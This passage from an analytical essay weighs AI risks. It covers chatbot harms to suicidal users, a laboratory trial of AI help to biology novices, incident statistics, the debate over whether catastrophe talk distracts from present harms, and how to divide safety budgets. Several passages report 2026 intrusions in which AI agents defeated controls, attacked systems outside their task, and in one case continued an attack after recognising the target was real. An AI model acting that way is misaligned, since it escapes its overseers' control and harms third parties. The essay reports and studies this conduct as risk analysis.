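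The expected mechanism of harm was also partly wrong. OpenAI had long tested how its models responded to users who mentioned suicide, but a model can respond well to one alarming message and still do badly over weeks of conversation with the same person. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which is where the families say the harm occurred.

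After OpenAI paid more attention to the problem, it reported that a new version of its model gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations. OpenAI measured this itself, and better responses in a test may not mean fewer suicides. Still, such a quick improvement suggests the company could have done more earlier. Some of the remaining measures would conflict with its commercial interests. For example, Chalkidis and Søgaard propose that chatbots shut down after a set amount of use to protect vulnerable people. They note that companies already impose such limits on free accounts to save money. China has since introduced rules for humanlike chatbots, including time limits and reminders.

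### A trial of help with laboratory biology

The risk that AI could help untrained people make a biological weapon is among the hazards developers have watched most closely. Much of the evidence for this risk came from tests in which models answered difficult written questions about biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' knowledge of biology helps beginners in a real laboratory.

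The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus not known to cause disease.

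The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

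So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial like this would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The combined estimate is more informative, because it makes a very large effect on beginners unlikely. It also suggests that experts and experienced forecasters expected too much when they predicted that 12 per cent would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it.

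Other research from the same month found that AI helped much more with work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology problems from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. The two results are compatible if the main obstacle in a laboratory is practical skill, such as keeping samples free of contamination, which people learn better by watching and practising than by reading.

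It is too early to call this hazard a false alarm. The trial ended in August 2025, and models have improved a lot since. It tested beginners, so it provides little evidence about people who already have some training and might use AI to get past a particular obstacle. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial does show that written tests can overstate how much a model helps someone in a laboratory, so developers who rely on them may be partly wrong about the mechanism.

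### Why a watched hazard may be quiet

So far, no attack is publicly known to have used a biological weapon that AI helped an amateur make. Precautions may have prevented such attacks, just as they may have reduced some of the pollution problems that the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked as small. Critics could therefore be mistaken if they took the lack of known attacks as a sign that developers have been watching the wrong hazard.

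There are at least three other explanations for the absence of attacks. The models may not be much help, very few people may want to make such a weapon, or the world may have been lucky. Counting attacks can't distinguish between these explanations, because the count would be zero under any of them.

The biology trial can separate the first explanation from the rest, because its participants used models without the filters. Beginners still got only modest help. This suggests that in mid-2025 the models' limits protected the public from unskilled attackers more than the filters did. The filters may still have stopped people with more skill, whom the trial did not include, and filters may matter more as models improve. Nobody seems to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models, so it is unclear how far this conclusion still holds.

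Cybersecurity was also a closely watched hazard, and the intrusions happened when developers had reduced the safeguards or wrongly believed that a test was isolated. This is consistent with the idea that safeguards may have helped prevent intrusions elsewhere, but it doesn't prove it, because the models also attempted attacks far more often in these tests than they do for ordinary users.

### Why incidents cannot rank rare catastrophes

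The number of reported AI incidents is rising. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, gives totals of about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. These come from records that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects from the news. The report cautions that the totals depend on what journalists cover and how the OECD collects the records, so they don't show that incidents themselves rose at the same rate.

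Fraud, false information and cyberattacks feature heavily in such records. For catastrophic risks, the World Internet Conference relies mainly on tests of what models can do and on expert judgement, since there is little real-world experience. Ranking hazards by the number of incidents would therefore put faked videos near the top and biological weapons at the bottom. Such a ranking might reasonably guide where the police and banks should act now, but it would be almost no help in judging which catastrophe is most likely.

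The record is still far too short to settle the disagreement over how likely a catastrophe is. The experts' 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years amounts to about 4.7 per cent a year. A sceptic might put the five-year chance at only 2 per cent, or about 0.4 per cent a year. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 95.3 per cent if the experts are right, and 99.6 per cent if the sceptic is. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should, after one such year, give the experts a 49 per cent chance of being right. After five such years, the figure would fall only to about 44 per cent.

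Incidents can still be evidence about a catastrophe if they share its mechanism. The intrusions of 2026 are evidence that a capable AI agent could get out of its developer's control, because the agents involved defeated controls or attacked systems outside their task. The intrusions don't show how often this would lead to a disaster, and they don't help determine whether loss of control is more dangerous than biological weapons or the concentration of power.

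The number of precursors people find also depends on how hard they look. Anthropic's first intrusion happened in April, but the company found it only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins. A developer that reports no such incidents may have safer models, or it may not have checked.

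## Whether concern about AI catastrophe takes attention from present harms

On 30 May 2023, AI researchers, executives and others published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that such talk distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud and false information. If the critics are right, warnings of catastrophe do harm even when the catastrophe is a real possibility. Judging their claim requires evidence about attention, money and law, which both sides have often ignored.

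### The distraction argument

The argument has four premises:

1. People and institutions have a limited amount of attention to give to the dangers of AI.
2. Talk of existential risk uses up attention that would otherwise go to present harms.
3. Present harms therefore get less protection.
4. The risk of catastrophe is too small or too distant to justify this loss.

Calling concern about AI catastrophe a "distraction" already assumes the last premise, because people don't call a warning a distraction when the danger is real and more urgent than what they were doing.

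In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) answered the statement on the day it appeared and mainly defended that premise. They argue that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They think most of the signatories expect runaway AI only after a scientific advance that nobody can foresee, whereas AI is already doing harm that people could reduce now. They also distrust the executives who signed, because the regulations these executives proposed would strengthen their own companies.

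A *Nature* editorial the following month told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editorial also claimed that such narratives encourage nations to race one another and let a few technology executives dominate the debate. Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

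More recent versions of this argument deal more with institutions. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claims that the fear of superintelligence diverts funding and policy attention, helps the largest companies escape regulation, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. He gives no figures for the diverted funding. Much of his case is that by November 2025 AI had shown none of the behaviour that the catastrophic scenarios require. He wrote before the break-ins of July 2026, and claims about what AI has not yet done go out of date quickly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the view that influential plans for governing AI create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

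*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few careful attempts to test the argument. For each effect that critics blame on talk of existential risk, they examined whether it happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. For example, critics say that the talk increases investment in AI. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the popularity of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and a richer industry could spend more on addressing both present harms and existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. Their evidence about laws ends in 2024.

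### The opposite complaint

Some people who fear extinction make the same complaint in reverse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the first to warn that AI could kill everyone, has complained that efforts to prevent this were derailed by small modern problems that obviously wouldn't kill everyone. Others in his camp say that "AI safety" came to include preventing biased and offensive answers, and that politicians who disliked those causes then dismissed warnings of extinction too. They also fear that money and talented people will go into fixing visible faults, which makes AI easier to sell without making it any safer in the long run.

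Yudkowsky's allies sometimes add that halting the development of more powerful AI would also prevent the everyday harms of future models, whereas a filter for biased answers would not stop an AI from taking over. This is true, but a halt would not help someone who has been wrongly refused a loan by an existing system.

The evidence for this complaint is mostly anecdotal. Both complaints assume that attention is limited, and psychologists have studied whether that is true.

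### The finite pool of worry

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber developed it to explain why public concern about the environment rises and falls. In *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk* (2006), she warned campaigners that raising concern about global warming could reduce concern about other risks. Early evidence supported the hypothesis. After the 2008 recession, for example, people became more doubtful that climate change was real or serious.

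Covid-19 was a much harder test, because a frightening new threat reached almost everyone at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. If the hypothesis were right, their concern about climate change should have fallen. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Slightly more people than before agreed that climate change was real and that humans cause it. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent Covid-19.

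People did talk less about climate change. Among UK tweets with location data, the share that mentioned "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before March 2020 to 0.064 per cent over the next six months. Tweets that mentioned "covid" made up only about 1.5 per cent of the total. If they had displaced all other topics equally, climate's share would have fallen only to about 0.143 per cent. People may have had attention for only one global threat at a time, or there may have been less climate news once lockdown had ended the mass protests of 2019.

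Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They suggest that attention may be finite even if worry is not.

Other researchers disagree. Smirnov and Hsieh found that people wrote fewer tweets about climate change as the pandemic got worse, and expressed less fear and anger in them. They take this as support for the hypothesis in Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*. But a tweet shows what someone chose to write about that day, which is closer to attention than to worry. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence on the hypothesis mixed and notes that worry about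 climate change has fallen during armed conflicts.

The findings about Covid-19 may not apply to AI. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a permanent worry for many British people. Opinions about the harms of AI are newer and probably easier to change. But extinction and discrimination are dangers of the same technology, so a frightening story about one could make people more suspicious of AI in general.

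Still, people can worry about a harm without giving it their attention. A regulator who remains worried about biased hiring software but spends the year on bioweapons has been distracted in the way that concerns critics.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the UK, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

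In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in how dramatically they were written.

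Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits in up to three ways: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. Reading about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If it also distracted people from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen.

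| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect of reading about existential risk | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Significance (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
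| Significance (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would probably look significant by chance.

Six of the seven estimates are positive, so if the headlines did anything, they usually made people slightly more concerned about present harms. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment. The distraction argument predicts such a drop, and this one narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. But the third experiment did not repeat it. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a drop that large. The two experiments differed in some ways that might matter.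 The second included British participants, and each person in it rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while people in the third rated all of them.

In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the two about equally significant, which is odd because existential harms include the end of humanity. Perhaps people who think losing jobs to AI would be very serious give it a nine, which leaves almost no room on the scale for anything worse.

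This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger a ten, so they did not have to choose between them. Asking people to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of danger would better test whether they compete for concern. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

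The article tests distraction in only one direction, but its experiments could also help test the complaint from Yudkowsky's camp, because one group read only about present harms and then rated existential risks. Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public.

The main objection to relying on these experiments is that public concern is not the same as money, staff or law. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The research on Covid-19 strengthens this objection, because it found that worry held steady while attention shifted. The experiments measured something like worry, so they leave the second premise, about attention, largely untested.

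### Attention and grants in 2023

For evidence on attention and money, Swoboda and colleagues draw on an essay by Grunewald, who looked at what happened in the months after warnings of extinction became prominent in spring 2023. He works on AI governance and says that he is closer to the people who worry about catastrophe. He considered five kinds of evidence and called each of them weak on its own:

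- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks.
- **Internet searches.** Searches for most present harms, and for the people and organisations who campaign about them, held steady or rose.
- **Followers.** Prominent critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender gained Twitter followers faster than before.
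- **Grants.** Two large foundations continued to fund organisations that work on present harms.
- **Environmentalism.** Grunewald considered whether climate change has drawn attention from older problems such as air pollution and the loss of habitats, and reached no firm conclusion.

Grunewald also estimated how searches for existential risk affected other searches, controlling for general interest in AI. For most topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. For each standard deviation rise in searches for existential risk, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Even the small fall for "AI ethics" was statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates depend on the assumption that nothing except general interest in AI affected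 both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is unlikely to be true.

The grants are the most useful evidence because they involve money, not just interest. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the AI researcher Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say when they would spend it.

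These figures cover a handful of grants from a few months, and foundations can take more than a year to change direction. They also can't show how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings of extinction. Suppose that total attention to the dangers of AI doubled in 2023 from 100 units to 200, and that the part going to present harms rose from 60 to 90. If the warnings attracted the extra 100 units, they increased attention to present harms by 30. If ChatGPT would have attracted the extra attention anyway, and present harms would have kept their 60 per cent share, they would have received 120, so the warnings reduced attention to them by 30. Grunewald's evidence makes it unlikely that attention to present harms collapsed, but it is consistent with both cases.

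### Laws and public bodies

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings) and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Talk of extinction had presumably not distracted him from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues report that Newsom objected to the vetoed bill partly because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

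In September 2025 Newsom signed a different law on catastrophic risk, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Two weeks later he signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind children that they are not talking to a person. The same day he vetoed a stricter bill on chatbots for children because he feared it could amount to a ban on children using chatbots. He did not say that catastrophic risks should come first.

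In April 2025, Congress passed a law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It passed no comparable law on catastrophic risk that year. China's recent rules on humanlike chatbots deal with users' dependence on them, which is also a present harm. These cases suggest that legislatures can act on both kinds of danger. Concern about catastrophe may still have weakened or delayed the bills on present harms, though in California their main obstacle seems to have been worry about restricting the technology too much, which also stopped the catastrophic-risk bill in 2024.

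Britain provides better evidence for the distraction argument. In November 2023 its government held an international summit on AI safety, where three of the four discussions of risk dealt mainly with catastrophe. The organisers said existing bodies were better placed to deal with problems such as bias. The government had set aside an initial £100 million for the group that became its AI Safety Institute, and in February 2024 it gave existing regulators £10 million to prepare for AI. A year later it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias.

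The comparison is not entirely fair, because regulators also have ordinary budgets, and nobody has shown that they would have received the £100 million without the institute. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study present harms from criminal use of AI, such as fraud and images of child abuse. The government seems to have favoured security over fairness, rather than future harms over present ones. But people who work on discrimination could reasonably say that they lost a place in the country's best-funded public body for studying AI.

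A good test of crowding out would compare the money and staff that many governments and foundations assigned to each hazard before and after 2023. It would also need to include places where warnings of extinction had little influence, to show what would have happened without them. Nobody seems to have done such a test. The count of conference papers by type of harm can't replace one, because the count did not include papers on loss of control.

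### Where the concerns help each other

When Hoes and Gilardi published their results in 2025, Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the 2023 essay with Lazar and Howard, said he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had thought so for more than a year. He said distraction had not appeared in policy either. Since Biden's order, he said, people who campaign about catastrophe and people who campaign about present harms had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed protections against both kinds of danger.

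Some safeguards address both present harms and catastrophic risks. An independent auditor with access to a company's models can look for discrimination and dangerous abilities. A duty to report incidents would cover a chatbot that encourages suicide as well as one that breaks out of a test environment. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, report that experts think solving current problems could help prevent extinction. Lazar and colleagues wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and be ready for new ones.

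Present harms may also make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI can worsen other existential risks, even if nobody builds an AI that escapes control. For example, false information could make it harder for governments to cooperate during a pandemic. If so, some work on present harms also helps prevent catastrophe, and the second premise is wrong that the two are rivals. The paper describes how this could happen but leaves estimates of the likelihood to later research.

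### Where they compete

Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that a developer that spends money on removing biased text from its training data may do little to stop a powerful model from deceiving people. Reducing present harms and preventing catastrophe can also require opposite policies. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, outsiders can study its biases and smaller firms can compete, but nobody can take the model back if it turns out to help people make weapons.

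Karpf, in *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies*, describes a subtler kind of competition for attention. He separates the harm a technology does when it works as advertised from the harm it does when it works badly and people use it anyway. Apple's AirTags work well, for example, and stalkers have used them to follow women. Automated systems for deciding who gets welfare have hurt poor people because the data were bad. Karpf agreed with the 2023 call to pause development of powerful AI, but feared that its supporters were imagining only the first type of harm. Someone who expects AI to become superhuman will want to test for dangerous abilities, and may not think to check whether a hospital's new software can diagnose patients.

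Karpf's point still holds even though AI has improved since he wrote, because a better model can still be unsuited to a particular job. It is also a stronger version of the distraction argument than the usual one, because it applies even when money is unlimited. People who have the wrong mechanism in mind will build the wrong safeguards, as British planners did when they assumed that nobody could contain a pandemic.

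### Whether the risk justifies the cost

Warnings of catastrophe may be justified even if they do take some attention from present harms. *Nature and the machines* criticises the *Nature* editorial for failing to consider the consequences of being wrong. If the editors persuaded people to ignore a real danger of extinction, the loss would far outweigh the benefit of any extra attention to present harms. That is a good reason not to dismiss the danger casually, but we still need to estimate how likely it is.

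The argument from urgency also needs more support than Lazar and colleagues gave it. How urgent a danger is depends on when people have to start preparing as well as on when the harm will come. A town that expects a flood in fifteen years, and needs ten years to build a wall, has to start building within five.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break 1,943 conclusions about AI into the premises behind them, and checked a sample against two human coders' work. People who disagreed about existential risk mostly differed in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how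 fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

Guests on one podcast do not represent everyone who argues about AI, and critics who care most about discrimination may rarely appear on it. But if Koçak and colleagues are right, much of the disagreement over distraction is about the fourth premise. Evidence that work on catastrophe took a grant from research on bias will not persuade someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten to oppose that work, and someone who puts it at one in a million will object to giving the work even a small grant. Grunewald reached a similar view after collecting his evidence, and thought both sides should spend their time arguing about how large the risks are.

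## How to divide effort among AI risks when their ranking is disputed

Governments and AI developers have to spend their safety budgets before anyone settles how likely a catastrophe is. Some ways of dividing the money do far less damage than others if the risk ranking they rely on is wrong.

### Two hazards and a coin toss

In the worked example, one hazard would cause 100 units of harm a year and the other 20. There are four units of effort to divide, and each unit put into a hazard halves its remaining harm. Suppose people know these sizes but not which hazard is the larger. If they put two units of effort into each, they cut both harms to a quarter and leave 25 + 5 = 30 units of harm either way. If they choose one hazard by coin toss and put all four units into it, they leave 26.25 units of harm when they guess right and 101.25 when they guess wrong, an average of 63.75.

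If people put all their effort into the hazard they suspect, and have a probability p of being right, this leaves 26.25p + 101.25(1 − p) on average. That falls to 30, the figure for an even split, only when p reaches 95 per cent. People who are less sure than that would do better to split their effort evenly, and better still to put more of it, but not all, into the hazard they suspect.

| Confidence in the guess | Harm left if all effort follows the guess | Harm left by an even split | Harm left by the best split | Units the best split gives the suspected hazard |
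|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63.75 | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| 80% | 41.25 | 30 | 27.5 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 30 | 30 | 24 | 3 |
| 100% | 26.25 | 30 | 22.4 | 3.2 |

The even split does well here because the first units of effort spent on a hazard achieve the most. But some safeguards achieve nothing until enough effort has gone into them, just as a fence along three sides of a field keeps no cattle in. If fewer than three units spent on a hazard achieve nothing, the even split leaves all 120 units of harm, while the coin toss leaves 63.75 on average. Spreading the effort is then the worst choice, unless people can find two more units of effort. They could then put three into each hazard and leave only 15 units of harm.

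AI safety probably includes some safeguards that help even when partly built and others that do little until they are nearly complete. A regulator with no engineers would learn a lot from the first few it hired. But if only half of the companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences, an attacker can buy from the other half. Whether to spread money across several safeguards therefore depends partly on how well each one works when half finished.

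### Ranking by expected harm

The standard advice is to rank risks by expected harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) bases much of its analysis on ISO/IEC's safety guide, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Multiplying probability by severity puts very different hazards on one scale, and anyone who disagrees with the result can point to the number they dispute.

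In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually and remain under human control, as earlier technologies did. They also think nobody has good enough numbers to rank AI risks by expected harm. Well-founded probabilities, they say, come from either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so forecasters rely on personal judgement and often differ by orders of magnitude. The ranking then depends mostly on which forecaster one asks. If a catastrophe would do a million units of harm, for example, a forecaster who gives it a one in ten chance expects 100,000 units, while one who gives it a one in a million chance expects one unit.

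Narayanan and Kapoor add that people can't be sure whether some policies would reduce the danger or increase it. They also doubt that anyone can measure the harm of restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the probability estimates are poor, but people who refuse to make them still have to judge how much effort each risk deserves. Someone who divides a budget evenly between two risks is acting as if the next pound would do equal good spent on either. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves rank the risks without giving figures. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own, by far the most speculative risk they discuss, and they conclude that inequality, job losses and the erosion of democracy matter far more if AI is a normal technology.

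One alternative is robust decision making, in which planners test each policy against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends it for AI because policies that depend on one set of assumptions tend to fail. Either people can't agree on the assumptions and do nothing, or they agree and are unprepared when the future differs. The even split in the example is robust in this sense, since it leaves 30 units of harm in both worlds, although it is the best choice in neither. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly argues that governments should not depend on a single forecast of progress to 2030, though its proposed framework is untested.

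### A low bar for irreversible disasters

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues instead that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors investigate many suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one is so harmful. Criminal courts guard against the opposite error, letting some guilty people go free so as to convict fewer innocent ones. Price thinks the same reasoning means that anyone who wants to set aside the danger of extinction needs a much stronger case than someone who wants to take it seriously.

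To show how low the acceptable risk should be, he uses commercial aviation as a crude upper limit. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is about one in ten million per flight. It isn't obvious what would count as a flight for AI. It might be the release of one model or the whole development of the technology.

A one in ten million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, which is serious but no worse than many ordinary hazards. To give this risk special priority, people have to count the loss of future generations as well, or believe that everyone dying is worse than the expected number of deaths suggests.

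The main objection to such a low bar is that too many risks would meet it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the present level of political concern about extinction needs a correspondingly strong argument, and he examines one of the two most prominent arguments for that concern. It holds that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals might seek it. But money also helps with almost any goal, and few people rob banks, because they care about other things too. Showing that humanity is in danger would require showing that AI systems are likely to want power enough to permanently disempower everyone to get it. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the leading mathematical one establishes this.

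As part of his case, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is weak evidence of how a model would act. In one of the 2026 intrusions, an Anthropic model recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. That is still very far from disempowering humanity, so the gap Thorstad identified remains.

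Price and Thorstad disagree less than it seems if one separates investigating a danger from paying to prevent it. A modest argument can justify investigation, which costs little compared with what people might lose, but it can't by itself justify a large share of the budget, because many other imaginable disasters would meet the same low standard. Thorstad also points out that doubts about AI catastrophe make spending on problems such as poverty and climate change relatively more attractive.

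### Resilience that does not depend on a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Wildavsky, favour resilience, society's ability to cope with harm and recover. They divide resilience measures into four groups and expect three of them to help however AI develops. The first protects institutions such as the free press. The second builds knowledge and skill, for example by funding research on AI risks and hiring technical experts in government. The third includes early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Measures in the fourth group, such as encouraging companies to publish their models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

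They prefer resilience to limiting who can obtain powerful AI, because a limit is a single safeguard that may fail. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay access by only that long. They compare AI with the early internet, when computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws and by repairing software faster, and governments did not restrict access to the internet. They admit that the transition was painful and that the US government has done little to build resilience, which requires many agencies and legislators to cooperate.

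In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues found little evidence about how well resilience measures work against AI risks. They add that targeted measures are hard to design without knowing which risks are most likely or most serious. A government that chooses resilience still has to rank risks, for example to decide between stockpiling vaccines and keeping offline copies of hospital records. Being well prepared in one area may also be of little use without preparation in others. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail.

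A more basic problem is that nobody recovers from extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) therefore broadens resilience to include measures that keep even the worst incidents recoverable. This is sensible, but people have to take such measures in advance, with some idea of how the disaster would unfold. That requires predicting hazards, which resilience was supposed to make less necessary.

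### Sorting risks by urgency and consequence

The World Internet Conference suggests choosing a type of response for each situation instead of ranking all the risks in one list. It judges urgency by how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. It judges consequences by how far the harm would reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

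| | Limited, correctable consequences | Widespread or irreversible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Less urgent | Routine checks and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |
| More urgent | Rapid response to stop the harm spreading | Tests before release, and ways to intervene afterwards |

Fraud with faked voices calls for a rapid response, the slow effects of AI on jobs and education call for monitoring, and a model that could help cause an epidemic needs testing before its release. Dividing effort this way has the advantage that different hazards often need different people. A bank's fraud team and a biologist who tests models, for example, do not compete for the same work.

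The scheme sorts risks by urgency and consequence, but neither includes the likelihood of a harm that has never happened. The World Internet Conference also sets no numerical thresholds. Someone who thinks AI could escape human control within two years will put that danger in the most serious box, while someone who thinks it impossible will leave it out. People who disagree about how to rank the risks will therefore also disagree about how to sort them. Even if they agreed on the boxes, they would still have to decide how much money to spend on each.

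### What the next unit of effort would achieve

All four rules start from the hazards, but people spend a budget on safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management in product safety helps people allocate resources by ranking efforts to reduce risk. Ranking those efforts can give a very different order from ranking the risks themselves.

Suppose that hazard A, which would do 100 units of harm, is hard to reduce. Each unit of effort removes only 2 per cent of its remaining harm, while each unit spent on B still halves what is left of its 20. The first unit of effort would remove 2 units of harm from A or 10 from B. The second and third would remove 5 and then 2.5 from B. The fourth does more good on A, where it removes 2 instead of 1.25. The best division of four units therefore gives three to B and one to A, although A is five times as large, and leaves 100.5 units of harm. Putting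 all four into A would leave 112.2.

Money that others have already spent matters in the same way. If A responds to effort as well as B does, and other organisations have already put six units of effort into it, less than 2 units of its harm remain. Another unit of effort would remove about 0.8 units of harm, compared with 10 for the first unit spent on B. A charity that funds the risk at the top of a list of the worst AI risks may be choosing one that many others already fund.

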